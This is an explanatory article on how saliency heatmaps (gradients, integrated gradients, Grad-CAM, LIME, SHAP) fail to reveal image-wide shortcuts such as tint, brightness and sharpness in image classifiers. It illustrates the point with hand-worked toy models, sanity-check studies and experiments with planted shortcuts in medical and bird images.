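# Shortcuts that heatmaps miss: texture, color and global image statistics

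## Heatmaps, shortcuts and image-wide properties

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "melanoma" or "benign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled examples, so nobody has written down the rules they follow. To find out what a network relies on, researchers often draw a heatmap (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the output. Heatmaps are used, among other things, to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no proper connection to the task, and so fail elsewhere. How well a heatmap exposes a shortcut depends largely on whether the shortcut occupies a distinct region of the picture.

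DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that look like it. One was a smaller imitation of the model that won the 2020 SIIM-ISIC challenge, a public competition. The team drew heatmaps of this model with three popular techniques, but could learn from them only that the model may focus on the lesion, and perhaps not always. That focus looks harmless, since dermatologists look at the lesion too. But the photograph's pink tint also influenced the model. The team confirmed that tint matters to such classifiers by shifting the color of 20,260 skin images and recording how each output changed. Skin can look pink because of the lighting or the camera's color balance, as DeGrave explained in *More than skin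 deep* (2024), a university news article from the Allen School.

A heatmap helps show which part of an image a model uses, but not which property of that part. If it highlights a skin lesion, the model could be using the lesion's outline, its pigment, or a pink cast that covers the lesion and everything around it. This gap is easy to miss because viewers fill it in without noticing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears and so leads people to conclude that ears are what matters for "catness". The ears' pointed shape, fur and color all occupy the same pixels. The skin-lesion maps alone are weak evidence against heatmaps, because the team reported its best-effort pictures and its failure to learn from them rather than a measured test.

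### How the main heatmaps are made

An image classifier receives a color picture as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). From this list, the network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is how fast the logit would rise or fall if that number alone changed by a tiny amount.

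The simplest heatmap displays the gradient itself, whose slopes can be positive or negative. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) got clearer heatmaps for ordinary photographs by ignoring the sign. They suggest this is because a ball gives positive slopes when it is white on a dark background and negative slopes when it is dark on a bright one. But without the sign, the heatmap no longer shows whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. Reducing the three color slopes to one value per pixel loses more of the same kind of information. DeGrave and colleagues also displayed absolute values in all their maps.

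Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. The idea comes from linear models, where the output is a sum of weights times inputs and each product is that input's contribution. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is coded as zero, a black pixel always scores zero. The map will therefore never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball.

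Both methods also fail where the output has leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns the input no credit, although the output is 1 and would have been 0 at an input of 0. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines as an uninformative reference input, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$, collects the slopes on the way, and multiplies by the distance:

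$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy case, the slope is 1 over half the path and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the whole difference. In general, the scores add up to the output for the picture minus the output for the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) still counts the method among the most popular of those that need a baseline. With a black baseline, the scores divide up the whole difference in output between the photograph and a black image, so the effect of a shortcut like tint goes into the same total as the effect of shape. Black pixels again score zero, because they match the baseline. This is a problem for melanomas, which are usually darker than the skin around them, so DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over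 many real photographs as baselines.

SmoothGrad reduces the speckle that makes raw gradient maps hard to read. It adds random noise to copies of the picture, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. In the original experiments, noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range worked best, and using more than about 50 copies made little difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye because there was no known right answer to compare them with. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad to clean up its own maps.

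Grad-CAM works on a layer deep inside the network instead of on the pixels. The networks it was designed for pass a picture through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the last such layer and averages the gradient of the logit over each feature map, which gives one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. On the networks of the time, this gave a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Each cell is a sum over filters, so if one filter responds to color and another to outline, both go into the same number.

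Occlusion methods remove parts of the picture and measure how the output changes, without using gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighboring pixels. LIME grays out random selections of patches and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present. The weights of that model become the heatmap. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each patch by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the patch's average effect on the output over the possible combinations of other patches.

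*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the limits of the theory behind SHAP. Once someone has chosen how to score every combination of features, only one way of dividing the credit meets three reasonable conditions. The theorem does not determine how to score the combinations, which for images includes choosing what replaces a removed patch. DeGrave and colleagues used the image's mean color, which removes a region's detail but keeps the photograph's overall tint, including most of the pinkness.

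All these procedures assign one number to each location. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, object that the resulting maps show which pixels contribute most but not how, and that they leave out properties such as texture, color and intensity. The original LIME paper had already acknowledged that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". *LIMEcraft* (2021) lists as a weakness of LIME that it does not show which image features contributed most. LIMEcraft lets users draw the patches by hand, but better patches do not solve this problem.

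### Localized, overlapping and image-wide shortcuts

Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. The test pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, so, as Hinns and Martens note, the shortcut is present in both and the accuracy looks fine. How visible the shortcut is on a heatmap depends on how it is distributed across the picture.

A localized shortcut occupies its own part of the image. The standard example is a watermark. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) reports that about 20 percent of the horse pictures in the training part of PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection, carried one, and that networks learned to use it. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on the patient's hospital, which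 it inferred from the left and right markers on the film. Investigators found this by combining heatmaps with comparisons between groups of patients. When a shortcut is localized, the location highlighted by a heatmap is nearly enough to identify it, because a corner with a watermark, for example, contains little else for the network to use.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much heatmaps can help people spot a shortcut. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing the LIME maps, 12 of the 27 mentioned snow or background as something the model might be using; afterward, 25 did. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The sample was small, and the students answered twice about the same pictures,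 so some may have improved just by looking again. The change was still large enough to make it hard to argue that heatmaps are useless against shortcuts in general.

The wolf experiment, however, left open whether the network was responding to snow or to brightness. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or simply a light background at the bottom, and the judges accepted either "snow" or "background" as the right insight. The maps showed the students the correct region, and the students could distrust the model without knowing which property it responded to there.

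Other shortcuts overlap the object, so the heatmap is expected to look right whether or not the model has learned one. If all the cars in a training set were red, a network could learn to detect red instead of cars, and a heatmap would mark the car in either case. *LIMEcraft* raises a similar worry that, without careful checks, one cannot be sure a model will recognize a car whatever its color. Texture poses the same problem. Selvaraju and colleagues admit that their coarse Grad-CAM map can easily locate a cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. When they combined it with a finer gradient-based map, the stripes became visible. That helps when the texture consists of distinct marks that a person can recognize, but it is less clear whether it would help with a smooth color or very fine grain.

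Image-wide properties, such as color balance, mean brightness, sharpness and traces of file compression, are spread over the whole picture. The pink tint of the skin photographs is one of them. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that the dependence on lighting and color balance came from accidental differences in how people took or processed the pictures. For example, a cancer clinic's camera might render skin a little pinker than cameras elsewhere. If most of the clinic's patients have melanoma, pinkness will predict melanoma in the training data. A heatmap has no particular region to highlight, because every pixel carries some of the evidence.

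These groups overlap, and the same color can belong to different groups. The dermatologists in the skin-lesion audit recorded erythema, a reddening of the skin itself, separately from "pinkness", which often extended evenly across the photograph. Snow behind a wolf occupies a region, but it also makes the whole picture brighter.

Several image-wide properties are easiest to describe by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. For example, a blurred print of a portrait keeps low frequencies, such as the broad shading between the light and dark sides of the face, but loses high frequencies, such as eyelashes and skin pores. A grainy print of the same portrait keeps the shading and the eyelashes but adds high-frequency speckle everywhere, including on the smooth wall behind the sitter. A network could tell the two prints apart without using anything about the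 face. Sharpness, grain and many compression traces are likewise differences in how much fine detail an image has, not in where an object is. An even tint or a change in mean brightness is at the opposite end of the frequency range because it doesn't vary across the image.

### Counterfactual images

DeGrave's thesis contrasts heatmaps, which show what most affected a prediction, with a family of methods that show how the input could have differed to produce a different output. These methods generate a counterfactual image, a variant of the original altered so that the model's output changes. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal photographs, includes an example in which the method turns a healthy eye into a diseased one by adding lesions, while preserving the blood vessels and optic disc that identify the patient.

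Such a picture might reveal which property the model uses because it shows that property changing. If the model responds to tint, the variant can come out pinker, and a person comparing the two versions can see the difference in color even if it isn't confined to one area. Blur, brightness and skin texture can show up in the same way. However, the network that generates the variants may also change things that the classifier ignores. DeGrave and colleagues found this fault in an earlier version of the technique they used, and modified the generator's training to remove it before showing any pictures to dermatologists.

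## Calculating the heatmap of a model that uses brightness or sharpness

A model small enough to calculate by hand can show how a heatmap misses a property the model uses. One such model takes a gray picture of four pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its output is the mean brightness minus 0.5, and it classifies the picture as "bright" if the output is above zero and "dark" if it is below. For the picture (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the mean is 0.6, so the output is 0.1 and the classification is "bright". We know from the formula that the correct explanation is the picture's average brightness, with every pixel counting equally.

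### Brightness in four pixels

Raising any one pixel slightly raises the mean by a quarter as much, so the gradient is 0.25 at every pixel. The resulting gradient map is correct, but no pixel stands out.

Gradient times input gives (0.225, 0.225, 0.125, 0.025). A common way to display such scores is to stretch them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which gives (1, 1, 0.5, 0). Stretching the four original brightness values gives the same result, so the heatmap is the picture itself with more contrast. However, it looks like the heatmap of a model that has found a bright object on the left.

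Integrated gradients has the same problem. Its slopes average 0.25 at every pixel, so all the variation in the map comes from the difference between each pixel and the baseline, which does not depend on the model. The table shows the scores for three baselines, both raw and rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, with the signs either kept or dropped before rescaling.

| Baseline | Raw scores | Stretched with signs | Stretched without signs |
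|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | (0.225, 0.225, 0.125, 0.025) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| Mid-gray (0.5) | (0.1, 0.1, 0, -0.1) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) |
| White (1) | (-0.025, -0.025, -0.125, -0.225) | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5, 1) |

With a white baseline, the dark pixel has the largest score because it differs most from white. The raw scores are all correct, since they add up to 0.6, 0.1 and -0.4, which is exactly how far the picture's output lies above or below each baseline's. But a reader who sees only a finished map without signs would conclude from the first row that the bright pixels matter and from the last that the dark one does. Keeping the signs makes the three maps identical, because changing the baseline shifts all four scores by the same amount and stretching removes the shift. The identical maps are no more informative, since each is again just the picture.

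Sundararajan and colleagues argued that a black image conveys an absence of signal for object recognition. For a brightness model, however, black is the strongest possible evidence for "dark". Using another baseline color moves the problem to different pixels, because pixels that match a constant baseline score zero whatever its color, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out. This happens to the third pixel in the mid-gray row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method makes such assumptions and recommends that researchers report them along with the heatmap.

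Heatmaps can also fail to show that a model uses color. Suppose a model measures how pink a photograph is by taking each pixel's red value minus the average of its green and blue values, and averaging the result over the picture. At every pixel, the slopes for red, green and blue are in the proportion 1, -0.5 and -0.5. If the software adds them to get one score per pixel, they cancel and the heatmap is blank. If it takes the largest absolute slope, the heatmap is flat, like the brightness model's. Only separate signed maps for red, green and blue would suggest that the model measures pinkness.

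### Sharpness and the many-to-one problem

The second model measures sharpness. It takes a row of pixels, squares the difference between each pair of neighbors and adds up the squares. For the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), a small white object on black, the output is 2, because there are two jumps of size 1. The gradient is (0, -2, 2, 2, -2, 0), and its absolute values are (0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0). The heatmap marks the object and the pixels next to it, although the formula doesn't refer to objects. On a wider object, it would mark only the outline, because pixels inside a uniform area have a gradient of zero.

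Integrated gradients from black gives (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), which is the object exactly. Now compare a third model, which simply adds up the two center pixels. It is a crude object detector, tied to one place. Its output for this row is also 2, and its integrated-gradients map from black is also (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Here the match needs no stretching and no dropping of signs. The two models nevertheless react differently when the picture changes:

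| Row of pixels | Sharpness model | Center model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Object moved left (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Edges softened (0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Black and white swapped (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Many different functions can produce the same heatmap, so a heatmap cannot identify which one the model computes. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025) respond to this by scoring wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients separate fine detail from coarse shading.

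Two models can share a heatmap, since any summary leaves something out. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods like integrated gradients and SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference in output from the baseline and which treat features separately when the model does. Suppose a user wants to know which of two ways the output behaves as one feature changes near the given picture, for example whether it rises or falls. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, some models of each kind give the feature the same score, so the user cannot do better than guess from the score alone.

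A one-pixel image shows why. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.5 and the baseline is black, or 0. Model A outputs the pixel's value. Model B's output rises from 0 to 0.8 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.3, then falls, passing 0.5 when the pixel reaches 0.5. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the pixel's actual value. With only one feature, the score must equal that difference, so the pixel scores 0.5 in both models. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A's output and lowers B's.

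The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of three collections of small images. They checked whether the scores predicted which pixels the output was sensitive to, and whether brightening a pixel would raise the output. On images, all the methods they tried performed close to chance, including plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. But they changed single pixels, so the experiment does not measure how well a person could recognize a tint or a blur from a whole map.

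The result has limits because the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the picture, and most methods correctly describe linear models such as the four-pixel brightness model. Someone who knew that model was linear, and had the raw signed scores and the baseline, could divide each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline and get 0.25 for every pixel except those that match the baseline. But the finished heatmap does not contain the numbers needed for this calculation, and image classifiers are not linear.

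As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model many times on altered inputs. In one worked example, they need roughly 20,000 runs to find out, with over 90 percent sensitivity, whether a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels. Testing an image-wide property can take far fewer runs. Darkening the whole picture, for example, requires only one more run, although someone has to think of trying it first.

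### The smallest change that flips the answer

One way around this is to search for the smallest change that makes the model switch its answer. To turn "bright" into "dark", the mean of the four pixels has to fall by 0.1. If we measure size as straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares), the smallest change that does this is to darken every pixel by 0.1, which gives (0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0). This picture lies exactly on the boundary, and any further darkening flips the answer. The change has size 0.2, whereas darkening a single bright pixel by 0.4 would have size 0.4. A person comparing the two pictures can see that one is darker all over, which is the property the model uses.

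For this model, the change is the gradient multiplied by -0.4, so it contains no more information than the gradient. But it is easier to interpret. A flat heatmap can be mistaken for a failed explanation, and subtracting the same flat pattern from the picture avoids this by making the scene look more dimly lit.

The approach also distinguishes the two models that shared a heatmap. Subtracting a tenth of the sharpness model's gradient from the row gives (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0), which lowers the output from 2 to 0.8. The result looks like a blurred version of the object, which suggests that the model uses sharpness. The smallest change that lowers the center model's output to 0.8 darkens the two center pixels to 0.4 and leaves the others black, which suggests that this model uses brightness in one place.

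Which change is smallest depends on how one measures size, much as the result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline. If "smallest" means the fewest pixels changed, darkening one bright pixel from 0.9 to just below 0.5 is enough, and the model again seems to rely on one spot. In deep networks, the smallest change may also be too faint for people to see, which would make it an adversarial example instead of a useful explanation.

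### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

The maps calculated so far don't show the property the model uses, but they do depend on the model, while some other heatmaps barely do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Their main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized more than 95 percent of them, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels. If a heatmap hardly changes in these tests, it cannot show what the network learned, including any shortcut.

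Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the tiger cat's stripes in a heatmap made with that combination, so the stripes are weaker evidence than they seemed. They may have appeared because they are edges in the photograph, whether or not the network used them.

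A bird's outline remained visible in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks of the network had random weights, although the signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately. For the four-pixel picture, random weights such as (-0.3, 0.2, 0.1, -0.4) give gradient times input scores of (-0.27, 0.18, 0.05, -0.04). If the signs are ignored, the two bright pixels still have the highest scores, because the method multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness.

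Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a standard routine that marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a trained model. The maps that failed looked very similar to this output. To explain why, they analyzed a network with a single layer of filters, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby filter responses are active. The pattern of active responses stays the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the filter is random. Leavitt and Morcos add that edges also catch people's attention, which makes such maps look right whether or not they reflect the model.

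Later work has narrowed these conclusions considerably. The first reply, to an early version of the study, came from Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients. In *A Note about*, they traced the apparent failure of their method on handwritten digits to how the comparison handled the scores. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline, black pixels score zero for any network, so the two maps automatically agree on most pixels. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4, roughly what multiplying the same digit by two sets of random numbers would give. When they also restored the signs of the scores, which the comparison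 had dropped, it fell to 0. They did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, isolated the effect of multiplying by the input. When they removed this multiplication from integrated gradients, the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomization was almost half as high. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplication. That comparison would have exposed the false object in the four-pixel example.

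The choice of task also matters. A digit image contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps for good reason. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the right map differs from what a random network would highlight. One task placed two photographs side by side, with only one determining the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant photograph, and its maps clearly differed from those of the random network. Yona and Greenfeld still accepted that a map independent of the model is useless for debugging it, but they doubted that the check is much help in ranking methods.

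Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. A map of pure noise does very well on the check because it never resembles the map from before randomization. Randomizing the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact, so features that the lower layers don't use remain irrelevant, and even a faithful map should stay partly the same. Several members of the team had developed a method that does poorly on the check, so they had a stake in the result, but the point about noise follows from how the similarity score is calculated. The team recommends using the check only as a yes-or-no test of whether a map depends on the model at all.

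Researchers still use randomization tests to check heatmaps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one as a complementary diagnostic and reports that one method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the network's last three layers were randomized. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a crop disease classifier on 40 apple images. After the final layer was randomized, the correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to about 0.3 or below only after earlier layers were randomized too. In 2018, SmoothGrad's maps had changed strongly when the labels were shuffled, so a method that passes one test on one network may not pass a different test or work as well on another network.

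Similar heatmaps also do not prove that the method ignored the model. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the whole backward calculation, including the routes by which credit travels from the output through the layers to the pixels. This distinguishes trained from randomized networks even where their heatmaps look alike. The many-to-one problem therefore also occurs in real networks, when the method's last step reduces all those routes to one number per pixel.

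### Hints in signs, totals and spread

Careful use of heatmaps can recover some of what the usual display discards. A signed gradient map that is flat and positive across a whole photograph suggests that the model uses brightness. The sum of a map's values can also give a hint. For the brightness model, integrated gradients sums to 0.6 with a black baseline and -0.4 with a white one. For the sharpness model, it sums to 2 with either, because a blank picture has no edges. Stretching each map to a fixed range hides these totals, as Sundararajan and Taly observed. But each total is the difference between the model's outputs on the photograph and on the baseline, so running the model on a black picture and a white one gives the same hint without a heatmap.

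In deep networks, these hints are harder to read. Binder and colleagues note that the gradients of common deep networks statistically resemble noise, which could hide a faint, uniform signal from brightness or tint. A heatmap spread over the whole picture may therefore mean that the network relies on an image-wide property, that it combines many small cues, or that its gradients are noisy. To test whether people can tell these cases apart, researchers have to plant a shortcut themselves, so that they know in advance what the network relies on.

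## Testing heatmaps on models with planted shortcuts

To plant a shortcut, researchers might paste a hospital tag onto the X-rays of one age group and train a network on the altered images. Before looking at any heatmaps, they confirm that the network relies on the tag. They can then check whether the heatmaps highlight it. The same design also works for testing counterfactual methods.

It matters to check that a network uses the planted shortcut, because it may ignore it if the rest of the picture is informative enough. An early test, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), used photographs in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had a bamboo forest. A correct heatmap was supposed to mark the background. But *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a network trained on these pictures could reach high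 accuracy from the background alone or from the animal alone, so a heatmap that marked the dog could have been correct.

### A tag, a stripe and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured models' reliance on shortcuts directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The study addresses a more practical problem than the randomization tests Adebayo led in 2018. It considers whether an explanation method could help an engineer discover that a network detects knee arthritis from a hospital tag, when the engineer knows nothing about the tag.

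The team used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a signal in one class at a time: a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blur applied to the background. To measure reliance, they took pictures that lacked the signal and had been assigned by the network to other classes. They then added the signal and calculated the share that moved into the contaminated class. They call this share the spurious score. If the tag moves 90 out of 100 such X-rays into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

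The team drew heatmaps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared the heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak resemblance, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one, and anything above 0.75 a strong one. They used it in three measures:

- The known-signal measure takes pictures that contain the signal and compares the shortcut network's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
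- The cause-for-concern measure takes pictures without the signal and compares the heatmaps of a shortcut network and a normal one. A high score is bad, because the faulty network's heatmaps then look normal.
- The false-alarm measure takes pictures with the signal and compares the normal network's heatmap with the shortcut network's. A variant compares it with the ideal heatmap instead. A high score is again bad, because the normal network then seems to use a signal that it ignores.

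The table gives some of the results for the hand X-rays. All three columns show how closely the heatmaps matched the ideal one.

| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

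The heatmaps mark the tag when the network relies on it, as the first column shows, but they also mark it when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs the two cases are almost impossible to tell apart, with plain gradients scoring 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that did not. A highlighted tag therefore doesn't establish that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores in both tag columns, for the knees and dogs as well. A printed tag has sharp edges, so this fits the randomization tests, where the method's heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector.

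The absolute scores can also be misleading. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the known-signal measure to artificial heatmaps in a toy task. A perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965, so a high score does not always mean that a heatmap is useful. Comparing networks that use the tag with networks that ignore it is more informative than looking at either group's score alone.

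For pictures without the tag, the heatmaps of the shortcut and normal networks had similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, except with guided backpropagation, where they reached 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't expose a shortcut when the user doesn't know about it. By their own rule of thumb, though, most of these heatmaps resembled each other only weakly. It is hard to tell whether the shortcut caused the differences, because two normal networks trained from different starting weights may also produce different heatmaps. An engineer with only one network also has no normal network to compare it with.

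All four methods did badly on blur, even when the test pictures contained it. Their known-signal scores were between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three collections. One reason may be that a blurred background, like the uniform areas in the sharpness example, has few edges for a gradient to mark. However, the size of the failure is less certain than the text suggests, because another table in the appendix lists scores of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

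### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The team warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV results, the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

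| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the shortcut model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judge the other explanations ineffective, but the heatmaps did have some effect. Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave both models a 4, while people who saw SmoothGrad gave the normal model a 4 and the shortcut model a 3, a statistically significant drop. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and would hardly stop anyone from deploying the model. People who saw influential pictures instead gave both models a 3.

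In the bird-and-dog study, too, people noticed that something was off but did not reliably act on it. For each type of heatmap, most users said it did not highlight the part of the picture they had expected. Their ratings of the shortcut model still varied widely. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* suggests that even when a method can diagnose a shortcut, people using it may not make reliable decisions.

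These results conflict less with the wolf experiment than they seem to. The graduate students who learned to distrust the wolf classifier saw snow in the pictures, and snow is easy to recognize and name. That case fits the advice from Adebayo and colleagues that heatmaps can confirm reliance on a visible signal if the user already suspects it, picks pictures that contain it, and makes heatmaps for the class associated with it. An engineer who has never thought of the tag might not do any of this.

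### Making the original picture useless

Zhou and colleagues used a stricter method to ensure that a network uses the planted signal. They collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse, such as two kinds of tern, and randomly gave each photograph one of two labels with equal probability, so that nothing about the birds predicted the label. They then added a signal to every photograph with one of the labels. A network that ignores the signal would be right only about half the time on average, so one with 95 percent accuracy must be using it.

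They chose signals that could slip into a collection by accident, and varied how visible each one was.

| Signal | Where it appears | Range of visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Darkening | Inside a central circle | 0.1 to 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 |
| Shift in hue | In a vertical stripe | 0.05 to 0.25 on a hue scale of 0 to 1 |
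| Random noise | In a vertical stripe | 2 to 10 percent of pixels replaced |
| Watermark | Somewhere in a fixed rectangle | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

The measure was the share of the heatmap's total absolute score that fell inside the region where the signal could appear. It applied to pictures without the signal too, because a network can also base its answer on the absence of a watermark. If the heatmap is right, the share should be close to 100 percent, however small the region is.

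The team trained 100 networks, and 70 percent of them exceeded 95 percent accuracy. On these networks, no method came consistently close to the target. SHAP did better than plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. When the region covered 40 percent of the picture, SHAP put 69 percent of the score there on average, compared with 40 percent for a random heatmap. Most methods found a watermark more easily when it was present than when its absence caused the answer. LIME, for example, can hide a watermark by graying out a patch, but it cannot add a missing one.

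The networks must have relied more on the signal as their accuracy rose during training, but only SHAP on watermarks showed this reliance increasing steadily. It was also the only combination that clearly improved as the signal became more visible. That is of limited help, because people can often spot a large watermark themselves and need explanations mainly for faint signals.

In another 120 networks, the team varied how well the bird species predicted the label. The better the species predicts the label, the less credit the signal should get. SHAP is designed to approximate the theory that predicts this pattern, but its heatmaps followed the pattern only for watermarks. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real audit, auditors train a network that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it.

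### Chest X-rays, where some methods did well

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) had more success in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays from the widely used CheXpert collection. They added one of three signals to between 0 and 100 percent of the X-rays that showed the condition: a hospital tag in a corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part. The test X-rays contained the same signal in the same proportion. The networks appeared to get better as the proportion rose, and at 100 percent they were almost perfect.

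The team examined only X-rays where adding the signal reversed the network's answer, so they knew the signal mattered in each case. They counted how many of the signal's pixels were in the top 10 percent of the heatmap, and checked whether the heatmap changed when they removed the signal. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues explain that the tag is small and so likely to fit inside one of SHAP's patches.

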